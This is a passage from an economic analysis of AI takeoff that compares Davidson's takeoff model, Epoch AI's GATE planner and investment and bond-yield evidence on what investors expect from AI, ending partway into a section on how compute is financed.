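| Quantity | Other values in the full report | Value in the 2023 summary |
|---|---|---|
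| Growth of the fraction in the largest run | 75%, 110% | 72% |
| Most that one run can cost, as a share of world output | 3% | 1% |
| Most that hardware research can cost, as a share of world output | 3% | 1% |
| Growth of hardware research before wake-up | 5%, 7% | about 4% |
| Largest share of compute for AI that does software research | 10% | 20% |

The summary describes the growth in the first row as both 72% and "~3X per year", which are inconsistent. A continuous rate of 72% is only a doubling each year (e^0.72 = 2.05), while tripling requires 110%. The 72% rate fits the summary's totals, because it puts growth just after wake-up at about 0.66 OOMs a year, which rounds to Davidson's 0.7. With 110% it would be 0.82. The "3X" could be left over from a draft in which the fraction rose tenfold every two years, or it could be a rounded figure for total spending on the largest run, which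 grows at 22% plus 72%, or about 2.6x a year.

The cap on worldwide spending was also revised, from 30% of world output to 10%. One passage of the full report still has both figures, giving the cap as 10% just before the question "Why 30%?". The 3% cap on a single run comes from the older figure, since a run that uses a tenth of all compute would cost a tenth of 30%. The same calculation with the newer figure gives the 1% in the summary, so the final caps are 10% for all AI compute and 1% for one run.

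### Would firms have a reason to invest?

Davidson lists as a limitation that his framework doesn't model why a firm would pay for training runs or research. A profit-seeking firm cares about the income it can keep, not the value AI creates for everyone else. Competition could drive prices down until customers receive nearly all the benefit. AI companies might then be unable to raise money for training runs costing much more than $5 billion, even if every investor understood what AI could do, which would make takeoff slower than in the model.

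Part of the answer is that the model's spending path is modest. Investors only need to be willing to buy what the factories can produce. A $20 billion market for AI chips that grows 22% a year reaches about $180 billion after ten years. That is 6% of the $3 trillion a year that AI could add at the wake-up threshold, so AI firms could pay for the chips by capturing a small part of that value. This answer was much stronger in 2023 than it is now. World spending on AI data centres is roughly $1 trillion in 2026, a third of the same $3 trillion, so firms would need to capture a much larger share, and how much they can capture has become an important unknown.

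Epoch AI's later *Announcing GATE* lists how much investment AI will attract, and when, among the central questions for its growth model. *GATE* (2025) gives a full description of the model, which includes adjustment costs, the extra cost of expanding a stock of capital quickly.

### Harder final tasks and an earlier wake-up

The date of wake-up depends on how much compute AI needs to do 6% of tasks, and the FTM's code ties this to the difficulty of the hardest tasks. A user chooses the compute needed for 100% of tasks and the gap in OOMs between 20% and 100%, and the code spaces out the easier tasks in proportion to that gap. If the gap is G OOMs, AI needs 1.5G/7 OOMs less compute for 10% of tasks than for 20%, and 2.5G/7 OOMs less for 5%. Interpolating to 6% puts the wake-up threshold 2.3G/7 OOMs below the 20% requirement, or about a third of the gap.

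Strangely, this means that investors wake up earlier if the hardest tasks become harder. Davidson's best guesses are that AI needs 10^32 operations to do 20% of tasks and 10^36 to do all of them. The gap is 4 OOMs, and wake-up happens at about 10^30.7. If a user decides that the last tasks need 10^39 but leaves the 20% requirement alone, the gap widens to 7 OOMs, the wake-up threshold falls to 10^29.7, and investors wake up about 2.5 years earlier. The opposite error occurs if one clever trick would take AI from 20% of tasks straight to 100%. The gap is then almost zero, and wake-up comes about three years later than in the best-guess case.

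The rule has some justification, since tasks that are widely spread in difficulty above the 20% level may well be widely spread below it too. But a researcher could easily conclude that the hardest tasks need much more training by trial and error without learning anything new about routine writing or customer service. Tying the requirements for easy tasks to the 20% requirement alone removes this problem. With that change, making the final tasks harder doesn't affect the date of wake-up, and takeoff in the 7-OOM example lasts 11 years instead of 8.6.

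The flaw affects comparisons between scenarios more than it affects the best-guess run. Anyone who changes the difficulty of the hardest tasks also changes when investment accelerates, usually without meaning to.

### One switch for every investor

In the FTM, chipmakers, cloud companies, research laboratories and governments all wake up at the same time, changing the pace of their investment when AI crosses a single threshold. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, describes this as a discontinuity in the model. Real investors hold different beliefs and have different amounts of money, so some would act years before others.

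A gradual wake-up would have nearly the same effect as a sudden one at its midpoint, because the switch changes growth rates and doesn't immediately change the level of spending. Suppose that growth in hardware research spending rose steadily from 4% to 17% over four years. By the end, the yearly budget would be exactly as large as if growth had jumped to 17% halfway through. The switch can't represent investors who change their minds, since the faster rates depend on AI's abilities and not on whether earlier investments paid off.

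The wake-up parameter is also hard to test. The reviewer proposed starting the model in 2012 and checking how well it predicted the following ten years. That would be a useful check on the ordinary growth rates but would reveal little about wake-up, which the model places later. The reviewer's other suggestion, to identify surprising predictions that people could check by about 2027, suits wake-up better.

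### The missing jump in spending

Changing only the growth rate also leaves out sudden jumps in spending. When people suddenly realise that they have been spending far too little, they might double their budgets within a year or so and then continue from the higher level. Davidson worried that leaving this out made the FTM too conservative, particularly for hardware research, where the benefits are delayed because cumulative research builds up slowly.

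In the toy calculation, if yearly hardware research doubled at wake-up and then grew 17% a year, cumulative research would immediately start growing at 10% a year instead of 5%. Computation per dollar would grow 52% a year from the start, a rate it would otherwise take nearly eight years to reach. The time needed to cross the 4 OOMs would fall from 7.5 years to about six.

Davidson doubted that the research sector could use so much extra money productively. His 17% refers to inputs adjusted for quality, and a laboratory that doubles its budget can't double its number of experienced chip designers in the same year. Some of the money would go to higher salaries and to people still learning the work. Six years is therefore close to the best that a doubling could achieve in this calculation, and doubling the budget alone would probably save less than the full year and a half.

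## What happens if investors can see the returns coming?

GATE, Epoch AI's growth model, produces the kind of sudden jump in spending that the FTM leaves out. Its investors know from the first simulated year what AI will eventually earn, so they invest without waiting for it to do 6% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho (2025), who both worked on GATE, report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the model's best plan for 2025 puts $25 trillion into AI, about 24% of world output, a figure they find puzzling.

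### The planner's problem

GATE has only one investor, whom economists call a social planner. This is an imaginary authority that runs the world economy for the benefit of a typical household. Each year the planner divides world output among five uses: consumption, AI hardware, hardware research, software research, and all other physical capital, such as roads and factories. The planner also divides the world's AI compute between training models and running them. The goal is to make the following sum over all future years as large as possible:

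∫ e^(−(β − n)t) × (c^(1 − η) − 1)/(1 − η) dt

Here c is consumption per person at time t. The household discounts the future at a rate β of 5% a year, and the population growth rate n is 0.25%. The parameter η controls how quickly extra consumption loses value as consumption rises. At the default of 1.45, doubling a household's consumption cuts the value of its next dollar to 37% of what it was.

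The budget constraint is:

L × c + I_Q + I_H + I_S + I_K ≤ Y

L is the number of people and Y is world output. The four I terms are spending on AI hardware, hardware research, software research and other capital. The world can't borrow from anyone else, so every dollar spent on AI comes out of consumption or some other investment.

A spending rule specifies where the money comes from, what triggers the spending, how high it can go and how fast it rises. GATE fixes only the first in advance, with households paying by consuming less. The planner needs no trigger and can spend any share of world output, up to all of it. The pace depends on how much more it costs to build quickly.

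By default, the planner has perfect foresight. It knows how much compute AI needs for each task, how research will improve chips and algorithms, and that AI will eventually be able to do everything. According to the *GATE* paper, a program finds the best plan by starting from a guess at five independent decisions for each of 160 years, then adjusting them until the household's welfare stops rising. First-year spending doesn't have to match real budgets, and Epoch AI warns in its documentation that the early years can look quite different from what people observe.

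The modellers chose a planner to avoid guessing how competitive AI markets will be. In a review for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub pointed out that sufficiently complete markets would reach the same solution as the planner, except for the effects of research benefits that spill over to others. In complete markets, people can trade claims on every possible future.

### Why the spending comes first

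The planner compares the cost of an investment today with everything it will earn later. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and Potlogea and Ho argue that AI would capture much of this after full automation. Spending a great deal just to make automation arrive sooner can therefore be worthwhile.

Suppose full automation is worth $50 trillion a year, and extra spending now would bring it about in 10 years instead of 11. The planner gains one more year of benefits, worth $50 trillion ten years from now. To convert that into today's money, the planner uses a discount rate that follows from the objective:

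discount rate = β + η × growth of consumption per person

If consumption grows 2% a year, the rate is 7.9% and the extra year is worth about $23 trillion today.

Foresight also gives the planner a reason to save less, because a household that will soon be very rich has little need to go without now. If consumption will grow 20% a year, the discount rate rises to 34%, and the same extra year is worth only $1.7 trillion today. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss this effect, and Benzell suspects that GATE understates it. He thinks people who expected an AI boom might cut their saving so much that the economy struggled to pay for the next generation of technology.

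In GATE's default simulation, the planner still invests heavily, largely because the returns are so close. At the start, the largest training run uses 5 × 10^25 operations, and AI can already do 10% of tasks. Under the default settings, the largest run has to grow about 230-fold before AI can do any more tasks, even when developers make up for limited training by running models for longer. But GATE's initial stock of AI compute can perform 10^28 operations a year, 200 times the starting run, so the planner could achieve most of that growth in one year by using every chip to train a single model. GATE has nothing like Davidson's 10% limit on one training run's share of the world's compute, which helps to explain how economic growth in the default simulation reaches 23% a year in 2027.

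GATE has no wake-up because its planner already knows the returns to AI. Epoch AI's launch post for *GATE* describes resources moving out of conventional capital and into chip factories and data centres while AI still produces little. In that post's default run, spending on AI starts at 20% of world output. Potlogea and Ho, writing three months later, reported 24%.

Either share would take most of the world's saving. The *GATE* paper puts gross saving at 27% of world output, or about $30 trillion a year. Its default capital stock of $450 trillion loses 6.5% of its value a year, so replacing worn-out buildings and machines would cost about $29 trillion. To find $25 trillion for AI, the planner has to let ordinary capital shrink, cut consumption sharply, or do some of each.

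### The cost of building quickly

The main restraint on the planner is the adjustment cost of compute, which GATE represents with a formula for the total bill:

I_Q = Q/(χ a H) × [(1 + a x)^χ − 1]

Q is the existing stock of compute, H is the computation that a dollar of hardware provides at list price, and x is the year's purchases as a fraction of the stock. The timescale a is two years, because chip factories have typically taken 1.6 to 2.2 years to build. The exponent χ is 4, though the modellers had less evidence for this value. They chose it because chip supply seems much harder to expand than ordinary capital, for which they use an exponent of 2.

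Dividing the bill by the list price of the chips shows how many times the list price the planner pays:

cost relative to list price = [(1 + a x)^χ − 1]/(χ a x)

For other capital, the total cost of investment is I_K = I_k + a_K I_k²/(2K), where I_k is the capital added, K is the existing stock, and a_K is one year. The cost relative to list price is then 1 + x/2, where x = a_K I_k/K.

| Purchases in a year, as a share of the existing stock | Cost of compute relative to list price | Cost of other capital relative to list price |
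|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 1.15 |
| 100% | 10 | 1.5 |
| 200% | 39 | 2 |

The stock of compute loses 30% each year as chips fail or become obsolete, so even keeping it constant costs more than twice the list price, as the second row shows.

Epoch AI's documentation overstates these losses. For a buyer who spends as much in a year as the existing stock is worth, with an exponent of 2 and a timescale of one year, it says that adjustment costs use up around 70% of the money. The formula gives a loss of 27%, with the other 73% becoming new capital.

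Steep adjustment costs make the planner spread purchases over many years. They also give the planner a reason to start early, because the cost depends on growth relative to the existing stock. Chips bought this year enlarge the stock, which makes next year's purchases cheaper.

But adjustment costs limit the number of chips bought much more than the amount of money spent. With an exponent of 4, doubling a very large purchase makes it cost roughly 16 times as much. At the default settings, the initial stock of 10^28 operations a year would cost only $10 billion at list price. Spending $200 billion would add about 1.3 times that stock, and spending $20 trillion would add about 5.1 times. A hundredfold increase in spending buys about four times as many chips. If most of the $25 trillion goes on hardware, nearly all of that hardware spending covers the extra cost of buying chips quickly.

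Recent experience suggests that the formula is much too steep. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, the growth rate in the table's last row, yet buyers paid far less than 39 times the list price, and computation per dollar continued to improve. One reason is that manufacturers could switch production lines from other chips to AI chips, while GATE treats any rapid growth in compute as equally difficult. Golub called the paper's assumptions about adjustment costs controversial and asked the modellers to explain their choice of formulas. The formula also treats the whole markup as output used up. In a real shortage, part of it would be profit that chipmakers could spend or invest.

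### A planner with doubts

An optional setting makes the planner unsure how much AI can automate. The user supplies a list of possible ceilings, such as 50%, 80% or 100% of tasks, with a probability for each. In every case, automation depends on compute in the same way until it reaches the ceiling, after which more compute automates no further tasks. The planner chooses the plan with the highest expected welfare and revises it as AI improves.

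When AI passes a ceiling, the planner rules it out and updates the rest:

new probability = old probability / total old probability of the remaining ceilings

For example, the planner might start with a 50% chance that AI can do at most half of tasks, a 30% chance that it can do at most 80%, and a 20% chance that it can do all of them. Once AI can do more than half of tasks, the last two probabilities become 60% and 40%. Epoch AI's documentation uses the same example but divides the lost 50 points equally between the two remaining possibilities, which gives 55% and 45%. The paper's formula is the standard rule for updating beliefs, and the documentation's version gives too much weight to full automation.

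Uncertainty lowers and delays investment. The planner might give up consumption to build chips that turn out to be worth little, which a risk-averse household wants to avoid. Potlogea and Ho tested a planner who saw a 50% chance that AI would never do more than 30% of tasks. They also reduced the apparent return to research, as described below. Initial AI investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still more than $16 trillion.

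Even the planner's pessimistic scenario, though, is an unprecedented boom that stops short of full automation. In the default simulations, economic growth can exceed 20% a year by the time AI has automated 30% of tasks. The test does not include anyone who expects AI to add only a percentage point or two to growth. Such a person would presumably invest far less.

The setting also leaves out other kinds of uncertainty. The planner always knows how much compute each task below the ceiling requires, even though GATE lets users set the training compute needed for full automation anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41 operations. The true ceiling is also always the highest on the list, so the outcome is always the best one the planner considered possible.

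### When others benefit from the research

A second optional setting accounts for the benefits of research that spill over to competitors and customers. It divides research spending by ξ, GATE's "R&D wedge", before calculating how much the research will improve chips or algorithms. The default value of ξ is 8, and Potlogea and Ho used 10. In the *GATE* paper, the planner makes a plan using these understated returns and keeps to it even when research works better than expected.

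Potlogea and Ho found that this barely changed investment in 2025, which they took as a sign that spillovers don't fully explain the gap between the model and reality. But a wedge of 10 makes the planner expect progress to be only 28% slower, a much weaker effect than if investors kept only a tenth of the benefit. This is because the growth rate of chip efficiency in GATE depends on research spending raised to the power 0.14, so dividing spending by 10 divides growth by 10^0.14, or 1.38.

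The return on an extra dollar of research also falls by 28%. The paper describes the wedge as lowering this return, but the printed formula would raise it because it lacks a factor of 1/ξ.

The wedge also applies only to research. The planner still receives the full benefit of every chip and every automated task, whereas a real AI company would lose much of that benefit to its customers and competitors. The test therefore provides little evidence on whether low private returns explain why companies invest less than GATE's planner does.

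### Why isn't the world spending $25 trillion?

Potlogea and Ho compare the $25 trillion with existing commitments of about $500 billion, such as Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. But the $25 trillion is for a single year, while the commitments cover several. A better comparison is with the world's investment in AI compute in 2024, for which GATE uses an estimate of $200 billion. The planner would spend 125 times as much. Even the roughly $1 trillion that the world is spending in 2026 is only 4% of the planner's figure for 2025.

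One possible explanation for the gap is that the world is investing far too little. Potlogea and Ho say they aren't sure of the cause, but they think the result should be "at least somewhat of an update towards current investments being suboptimally low", though they add that the harms of AI development count against this. They argue that if the model is even close to right, current spending is too cautious and talk of a bubble is mistaken.

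It's hard to accept this conclusion while rejecting the model's other predictions. Potlogea and Ho think it extremely unlikely that the world economy will grow 23% in 2027, and Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of growth above 20% at about one in a thousand. But investing $25 trillion pays off so soon because growth is fast, and without that growth, much of the case for spending so much in 2025 disappears. That leaves a weaker claim, that the gains from full automation would justify much higher spending by anyone confident that it is coming.

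Many investors aren't confident that the returns will come. Potlogea and Ho suggest that investors may expect regulation to slow AI use, or governments to tax away unusually high profits. Investors may also doubt that robots will become cheap enough to do physical work. Psychology could matter too, since people tend to avoid bets with unknown odds, expect life to continue as normal, and copy one another. These doubts could explain much more of the gap than the uncertainty setting suggests, because even the pessimistic case in that setting involves a boom. Asset prices offer separate evidence of what investors believe.

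Investors who did expect full automation might still hold back if they thought others would receive most of the benefit. Fradkin cites research suggesting that society invests too little in general-purpose technologies for this reason. Competition can have the opposite effect. Golub notes that when the winner takes most of a market, companies may invest too much in the short run to secure a future monopoly. Benzell expects rival laboratories to duplicate one another's training runs and would divide GATE's training compute by about five to allow for it. Fradkin guesses that the difficulty of capturing the gains matters more than competition, but neither economist has an estimate.

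Golub also doesn't think it obvious that society would benefit from more investment in AI research, because companies ignore some of the harm they may cause as well as some of the benefit. The harms he mentions are loss of control over weapons, biological hazards and political instability. He calls a study of how taxes, subsidies and other distortions change the planner's path the "lowest-hanging fruit" for later work. Such a study would test the private-returns explanation much better than the existing wedge does.

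### Is the model wrong?

Epoch AI's launch post for *GATE* describes the immediate 20% spending share as unrealistic and links it to the model's limitations. One limitation is that AI in GATE can replace workers in every job without extra equipment such as robots. Benzell argues that full automation would require completely different physical capital from what the world has now. Building it would take time and money that GATE leaves out, so the returns on early AI spending would arrive later and be smaller.

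Benzell also objects to using a planner to determine how much the world saves. Governments can change national saving by running large deficits, and automation would move income from workers to owners of capital, who may save at different rates. He would rather let users set the saving rate themselves. That would make GATE easier to understand and remove the $25 trillion result. But it would also remove the model's main contribution on investment, which is to work out how much spending the expected returns would justify.

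The range of settings is also too narrow. When Benzell chose the most pessimistic values the online version allowed, the model still predicted growth of about 10% in 2030. Users can therefore delay the boom, but they can't easily explore a future without one.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks GATE is too conservative. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he praises it for modeling how revenue from AI pays for more chip factories, which he considers an improvement on earlier takeoff models. But he argues that its assumptions effectively leave out AI that works faster or better than any human, which might speed up research or build chip factories much more quickly. When Greenblatt ran the model's 95th-percentile scenario, the results were much less aggressive than the takeoff he considers most likely.

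His objections don't clearly imply that the planner should spend more in 2025. Superhuman AI would be worth more than the human labour it replaced, which would justify spending more to reach it sooner. But if it could also make factories cheap to build, the planner would have a reason to delay some construction until it was available.

Potlogea and Ho take some reassurance from the fact that some critics think GATE overstates AI's effects while others think it understates them. But the sceptics' objections do more damage to the $25 trillion figure for spending in 2025. A lack of robots and slow adoption would reduce returns in the first few years, when the planner expects the investment to begin paying off. Superhuman AI would matter mostly later, and a planner who expects rapid growth discounts later gains heavily.

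## What do investors' actions say they expect?

GATE's planner sees the returns to AI in advance, while the FTM's investors notice them only when AI can do 6% of tasks. Economists can compare both assumptions with what real investors do. Companies tend to build more when they expect higher returns, and savers tend to demand more interest on long loans when they expect faster growth. In 2026, companies are building as if AI had made their equipment far more productive, but bond prices give little sign that savers expect explosive growth.

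### From spending to expected returns

A company that maximises profit keeps adding data centres until the last one only just covers its cost, which means it has a net present value of zero. Suppose equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and investors require a 15% return. The last $100 of equipment must earn $40 a year. If the company owned 2.7 times as much equipment and nothing else had changed, the last $100 would earn only about $21 because of diminishing returns. The company would buy that much only if it believed the equipment had become more productive.

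Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, use this reasoning to estimate how much more productive. They divide the economy into an AI sector and everything else. In each sector,

output = productivity^(2/3) × capital^(1/3)

In this formula, the capital that firms want is proportional to productivity, so both rise by the same percentage. The AI sector's productivity is usually constant but occasionally jumps, and the paper calls such a jump a "rare boom".

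The data cover Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. In 2022, before the boom, the five companies' capital expenditure was $155 billion. If that only replaced worn-out equipment, and a quarter wears out each year, they owned $620 billion of it. Their spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, including forecasts. If the capital they want grew by a factor m at the start of that period, then

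0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25m = 2,452/620

The left side adds up the first year's replacements, the new equipment, and three years of replacements for the larger stock. Solving the equation gives m = 2.7.

None of the five companies has issued formal guidance for 2027, but the result doesn't depend heavily on that year. If spending stayed at its 2026 level, m would be 2.4. The starting stock matters more, because the 2022 figure includes Amazon's warehouses and other things unrelated to AI. If half of the 2022 spending was unrelated to AI and continued unchanged, m would be 4.4.

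Wachter and Wachter estimate that a 2.7-fold rise in productivity eventually raises the AI sector's output from about $870 billion a year to $2.3 trillion. The gain is about 5% of US GDP, which is a lot for one technology but far less than full automation would bring. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, envisions a data centre full of AIs more capable than Nobel laureates, which Wachter and Wachter value at $52 trillion a year, about 22 times the $2.3 trillion. Firms that were sure such a data centre was imminent would want far more equipment than these five are buying.

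The calculation assumes that firms can buy any amount of equipment at a constant price, but they might not be able to. If shortages of chips or power limit their purchases, spending understates what firms expect.

### The odds of further booms

Wachter and Wachter then allow for two more jumps of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each with a 50% probability. This produces three scenarios.

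| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | AI sector's share of output | Gain in GDP from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 20% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58% |

Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% to represent the greatest possible uncertainty about whether a jump occurs, rather than deriving it from the investment data. They chose the dates partly because industry forecasts cover those years. The spending by itself supports only the first row.

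After 2030 the yearly probability of a 2.7-fold jump falls to 4%, which the paper derives from share prices. The companies in the S&P 500 index pay dividends of about 1% of their market value. If investors require a real return of 8%, they must expect dividends to grow about 7% a year, and a 4% yearly chance of the jump gives the AI sector that average growth rate. This is the weakest step in the paper, because it treats growth in the whole market's dividends as growth in the AI sector and ignores share buybacks, which can raise dividends per share without any growth in total profits.

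### Surprise or anticipation?

The first jump in the model resembles a wake-up, because productivity rises unexpectedly before 2024 and firms respond by investing. Firms partly anticipate the later jumps. When the chance of another jump goes to 50% in 2028, the capital that firms want rises from $1.7 trillion to $3.0 trillion before that jump occurs.

The same formula shows why spending can't reveal whether firms are now reacting to products that already work or gambling on much better ones. Firms that had seen no jump would also want 2.7 times as much capital if each year they saw a 50% chance of a 4.9-fold jump the next year. A 10% chance of a 33-fold jump would have the same effect.

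Under standard adjustment costs, investment jumps after a single surprise and then slows as firms approach the amount of capital they want. Actual spending has accelerated, growing 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025, with 98% growth forecast for 2026. Firms may have raised their expectations several times, which would fit a gradual change in beliefs better than a single sudden one. But they may also have wanted the equipment from the start and had to wait for factories and power stations.

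### Rivals, credit and bubbles

If the last dollar of investment doesn't exactly break even, the estimate of 2.7 is too high or too low. A company with market power may hold back investment to keep prices high, and cautious managers may invest less than would be profitable. In either case, the true expected gain would be larger.

Rivalry, by contrast, lowers the productivity gain that investment implies. When the winner takes most of a market, each firm may build for a share that the others also expect to win. If the five companies are together planning to serve twice the market that will exist, the implied gain falls from 2.7-fold to about 1.35-fold. Fear of losing existing profits lowers it further, since a company might rationally spend $100 billion to protect $150 billion of them even if AI brought in no new revenue for the industry as a whole.

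Wachter and Wachter respond by repeating the calculation for each firm as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied gains range from 2.0-fold at Amazon to 6.1-fold at Oracle. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a firm that expects to take its rivals' customers will expand even if its technology hasn't improved. The calculation would count that expansion as higher productivity.

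Cheap credit explains the scale of the boom less convincingly. In the model, cutting the required return from 15% to 10% raises desired capital by only 22%. For credit alone to produce a 2.7-fold rise, investors would have to accept a real return of about −4% a year. Easy borrowing could still matter for a weaker company that couldn't otherwise raise funds, and it could add to the effects of optimism or rivalry. Total spending combines the effects of all these motives.

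The firms could also be mistaken. The method estimates what managers believe, and Wachter and Wachter say that the productivity gain appears in investment data but not yet in productivity data. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, describes how temporary optimism could still have lasting effects. If the optimism lasts until firms have built enough capital, the economy can stay on a high-investment path after share prices fall, but otherwise it returns to where it began.

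### The argument from interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, try to infer investors' beliefs from real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer, as with GATE's planner, or if they expect to die soon. Lenders would therefore demand higher rates if they expected AI to raise economic growth to 30% a year or to cause human extinction. Share prices are harder to interpret, since extinction would make shares worthless while rapid growth might raise or lower their value.

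Chow and colleagues show that higher long-term real rates have tended to precede faster growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. They find a similar link in surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. All this evidence comes from ordinary growth rates, so applying it to 30% growth relies on theory.

The original version of the argument, the post *AGI and the EMH* (2023), noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. It argued that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

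Real rates have since become high by recent standards. Advisor Perspectives' *3% Real TIPS Yields* (2026) reports that the yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds was 3.05% in mid-July, the highest since the Treasury reintroduced them in 2010. Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026) gives the ten-year real yield as 2.95% on 3 December. But the 30-year yield reached 4.40% between 1998 and 2001, so real yields this high can be explained without transformative AI.

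These yields are far below what GATE's assumptions would require. In GATE, the discount rate is 34% a year when expected consumption growth is 20% a year. Bond investors therefore don't share that growth forecast. They may not yet have considered how AI could affect growth, or they may have considered it and expect ordinary growth. Either would give a yield near 3%.

Bond yields are also a poor detector of modest probabilities. Suppose there is a probability q that within T years people will be either dead or so rich that an extra dollar means almost nothing to them. A bond that pays out in T years is then worth only 1 − q of its ordinary price, which raises its yearly yield by

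−ln(1 − q)/T

A 10% probability of transformative AI adds only 0.35 percentage points to the yield on a 30-year bond, and a 50% probability adds 2.3. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin gave the 30-year real yield as 2.75% at the end of March, so it rose 0.3 points by mid-July. A movement of that size could hide the effect of a 10% chance of transformative AI. Low rates are therefore strong evidence against confidence that explosive growth is coming, but only weak evidence against the view that it might.

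Uncertainty about growth weakens the signal further, because cautious households save more when they don't know how rich they will be. In Wachter and Wachter's calculations, with moderately risk-averse households, real rates rise by only about half a percentage point even though the economy eventually grows 7% a year on average. The boom in data centres may therefore be compatible with calm bond markets.

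### Did AI cause the rise in real rates?

Forecasters disagree about how much of the recent rise in long-term yields comes from AI. According to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026), strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of it to AI, mostly through expected growth, and give more weight to inflation and government deficits. Halperin thinks technology companies' borrowing is probably pushing rates up too. So AI investment could raise rates even if lenders expected nothing unusual from AI.

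Sharp falls in AI shares provide a rough test of whether hopes for AI had been keeping bond yields high, since bad news for AI should then have lowered yields. MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) reports that yields fell sharply during the October sell-off, but attributes this to panic buying of safe assets, which happens in many stock market falls. In early November, another AI sell-off left yields almost unchanged. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, takes this as evidence that deficits are keeping yields high. Neither episode isolates the effect of beliefs about growth, but together they give little reason to attribute most of the rise in yields to AI.

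Andrews and Farboodi test this more systematically in the July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*. They examined US bond yields around 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The fall was concentrated around releases that led forecasters on the website Metaculus to expect general AI sooner. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, the result is statistically significant over the 15 trading days on either side of a release, but not over the 30 trading days on either side.

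In the simplest model, each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.5 points, enough to cancel most ordinary growth unless other news offset it. An effect this large makes the simple interpretation hard to believe.

### Who would gain, and who could bet on it?

Good AI news could raise or lower bond yields, depending on who gains. Yields could fall if the people who buy bonds don't expect to share in the gains. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. The result depends on AI affecting households differently. In an earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca found that rates would rise substantially if each household's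 share of AI labour depended on its wealth when AI arrived.

Andrews and Farboodi cite work by Björkegren that fits this explanation. It shows that yields fall when companies release closed models but rise when they release open ones. Open models, which anyone can download, may spread the gains more widely. Kung, Lustig and Paron offer another explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. They argue that faster growth makes government debt safer, so investors accept a lower yield.

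Perhaps few traders consider transformative AI at all, though market movements around model releases suggest that some do. Those who expect it may be unable to move prices much. To bet on higher real rates, they would have to borrow heavily or sell long-term bonds short, possibly for years, in a Treasury market worth $32 trillion. They benefit only if other traders come to agree with them before AI arrives, because afterward they would be either already rich or dead, and the profits would be of little use to them.

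### Believers who borrow from sceptics

Halperin points out that people in San Francisco are committing tens of billions of dollars on the basis of a belief that financial market prices don't reflect. A model with a single wake-up or a single planner can't represent this disagreement. The companies building data centres can act on high expectations while borrowing from savers with low ones, whose doubts keep the loans cheap.

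If savers also came to expect rapid growth, capital would become much more expensive. Suppose everyone expected growth to rise from 2% to 30%, and each extra point of growth added one point to real interest rates. The return that investors require from AI equipment would rise from 15% to 43%. By Wachter and Wachter's formula, firms would then want 55% less capital at any given level of productivity. The expected gains might well outweigh this, but investment would speed up less if everyone expected rapid growth than if only the companies doing the building expected it.

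## Who pays for the compute: AI's customers or the capital markets?

Companies that expect a lot from AI can borrow from savers who expect much less, but how much they need to borrow depends on how much their customers pay. In the third quarter of 2026, payments from customers covered nearly all of Anthropic's operating costs and about half of OpenAI's. Several companies that build data centres for them spent more cash than they brought in.

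### Two sources of money

A company's compute budget has two parts:

next year's compute budget = (share of revenue reinvested × this year's revenue) + outside finance

Outside finance comes from people who aren't customers. They either buy part of the company (equity) or lend it money that it must repay with interest (debt).

Without outside finance, a company's compute budget can grow faster than its revenue only while the company raises the share of revenue it reinvests. Raising that share from 50% to 80% gives a one-time 1.6x increase, and the share can't pass 100%. Once the share stops rising, the budget grows only as fast as revenue. Outside finance lifts this limit for as long as investors believe the revenue will come.

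Suppose AI companies' revenue is $100 billion this year and doubles every year, and they spend half of it on compute. Suppose also that investors add two dollars for every dollar the companies reinvest.

| Year | From revenue | From investors | Total budget | Budget if investors stop after year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 billion | $100 billion | $150 billion | $150 billion |
| 2 | $100 billion | $200 billion | $300 billion | $100 billion |
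| 3 | $200 billion | $400 billion | $600 billion | $200 billion |

When investors stop, the budget falls by a third in year 2 even though revenue has doubled. If investors supplied a fraction f of the old budget and revenue grows by a factor g, then

new budget / old budget = g × (1 − f)

The budget shrinks unless g is greater than 1/(1 − f), which is 3 in this example. The last column is probably too optimistic, because companies that can buy less compute will tend to sell less AI. If revenue grew only 1.5x after the cut, the year 3 budget would be $150 billion, no higher than in year 1.

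A company that expands quickly can have negative cash flow and need outside finance even when all its investments are profitable. In Wachter and Wachter's calculation, $100 of equipment has to earn $40 a year, and $25 of that replaces what wears out. The remaining $15 can buy more equipment, so an owner who relies on these earnings alone can expand by 15% a year. Doubling the equipment in one year would take $125, including the $25 for replacements, and investors would have to supply the $85 that earnings don't cover.

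### Revenue and borrowing in takeoff models

Most takeoff models leave this equation out.

| Model | Role of AI revenue | Limit on borrowing |
|---|---|---|
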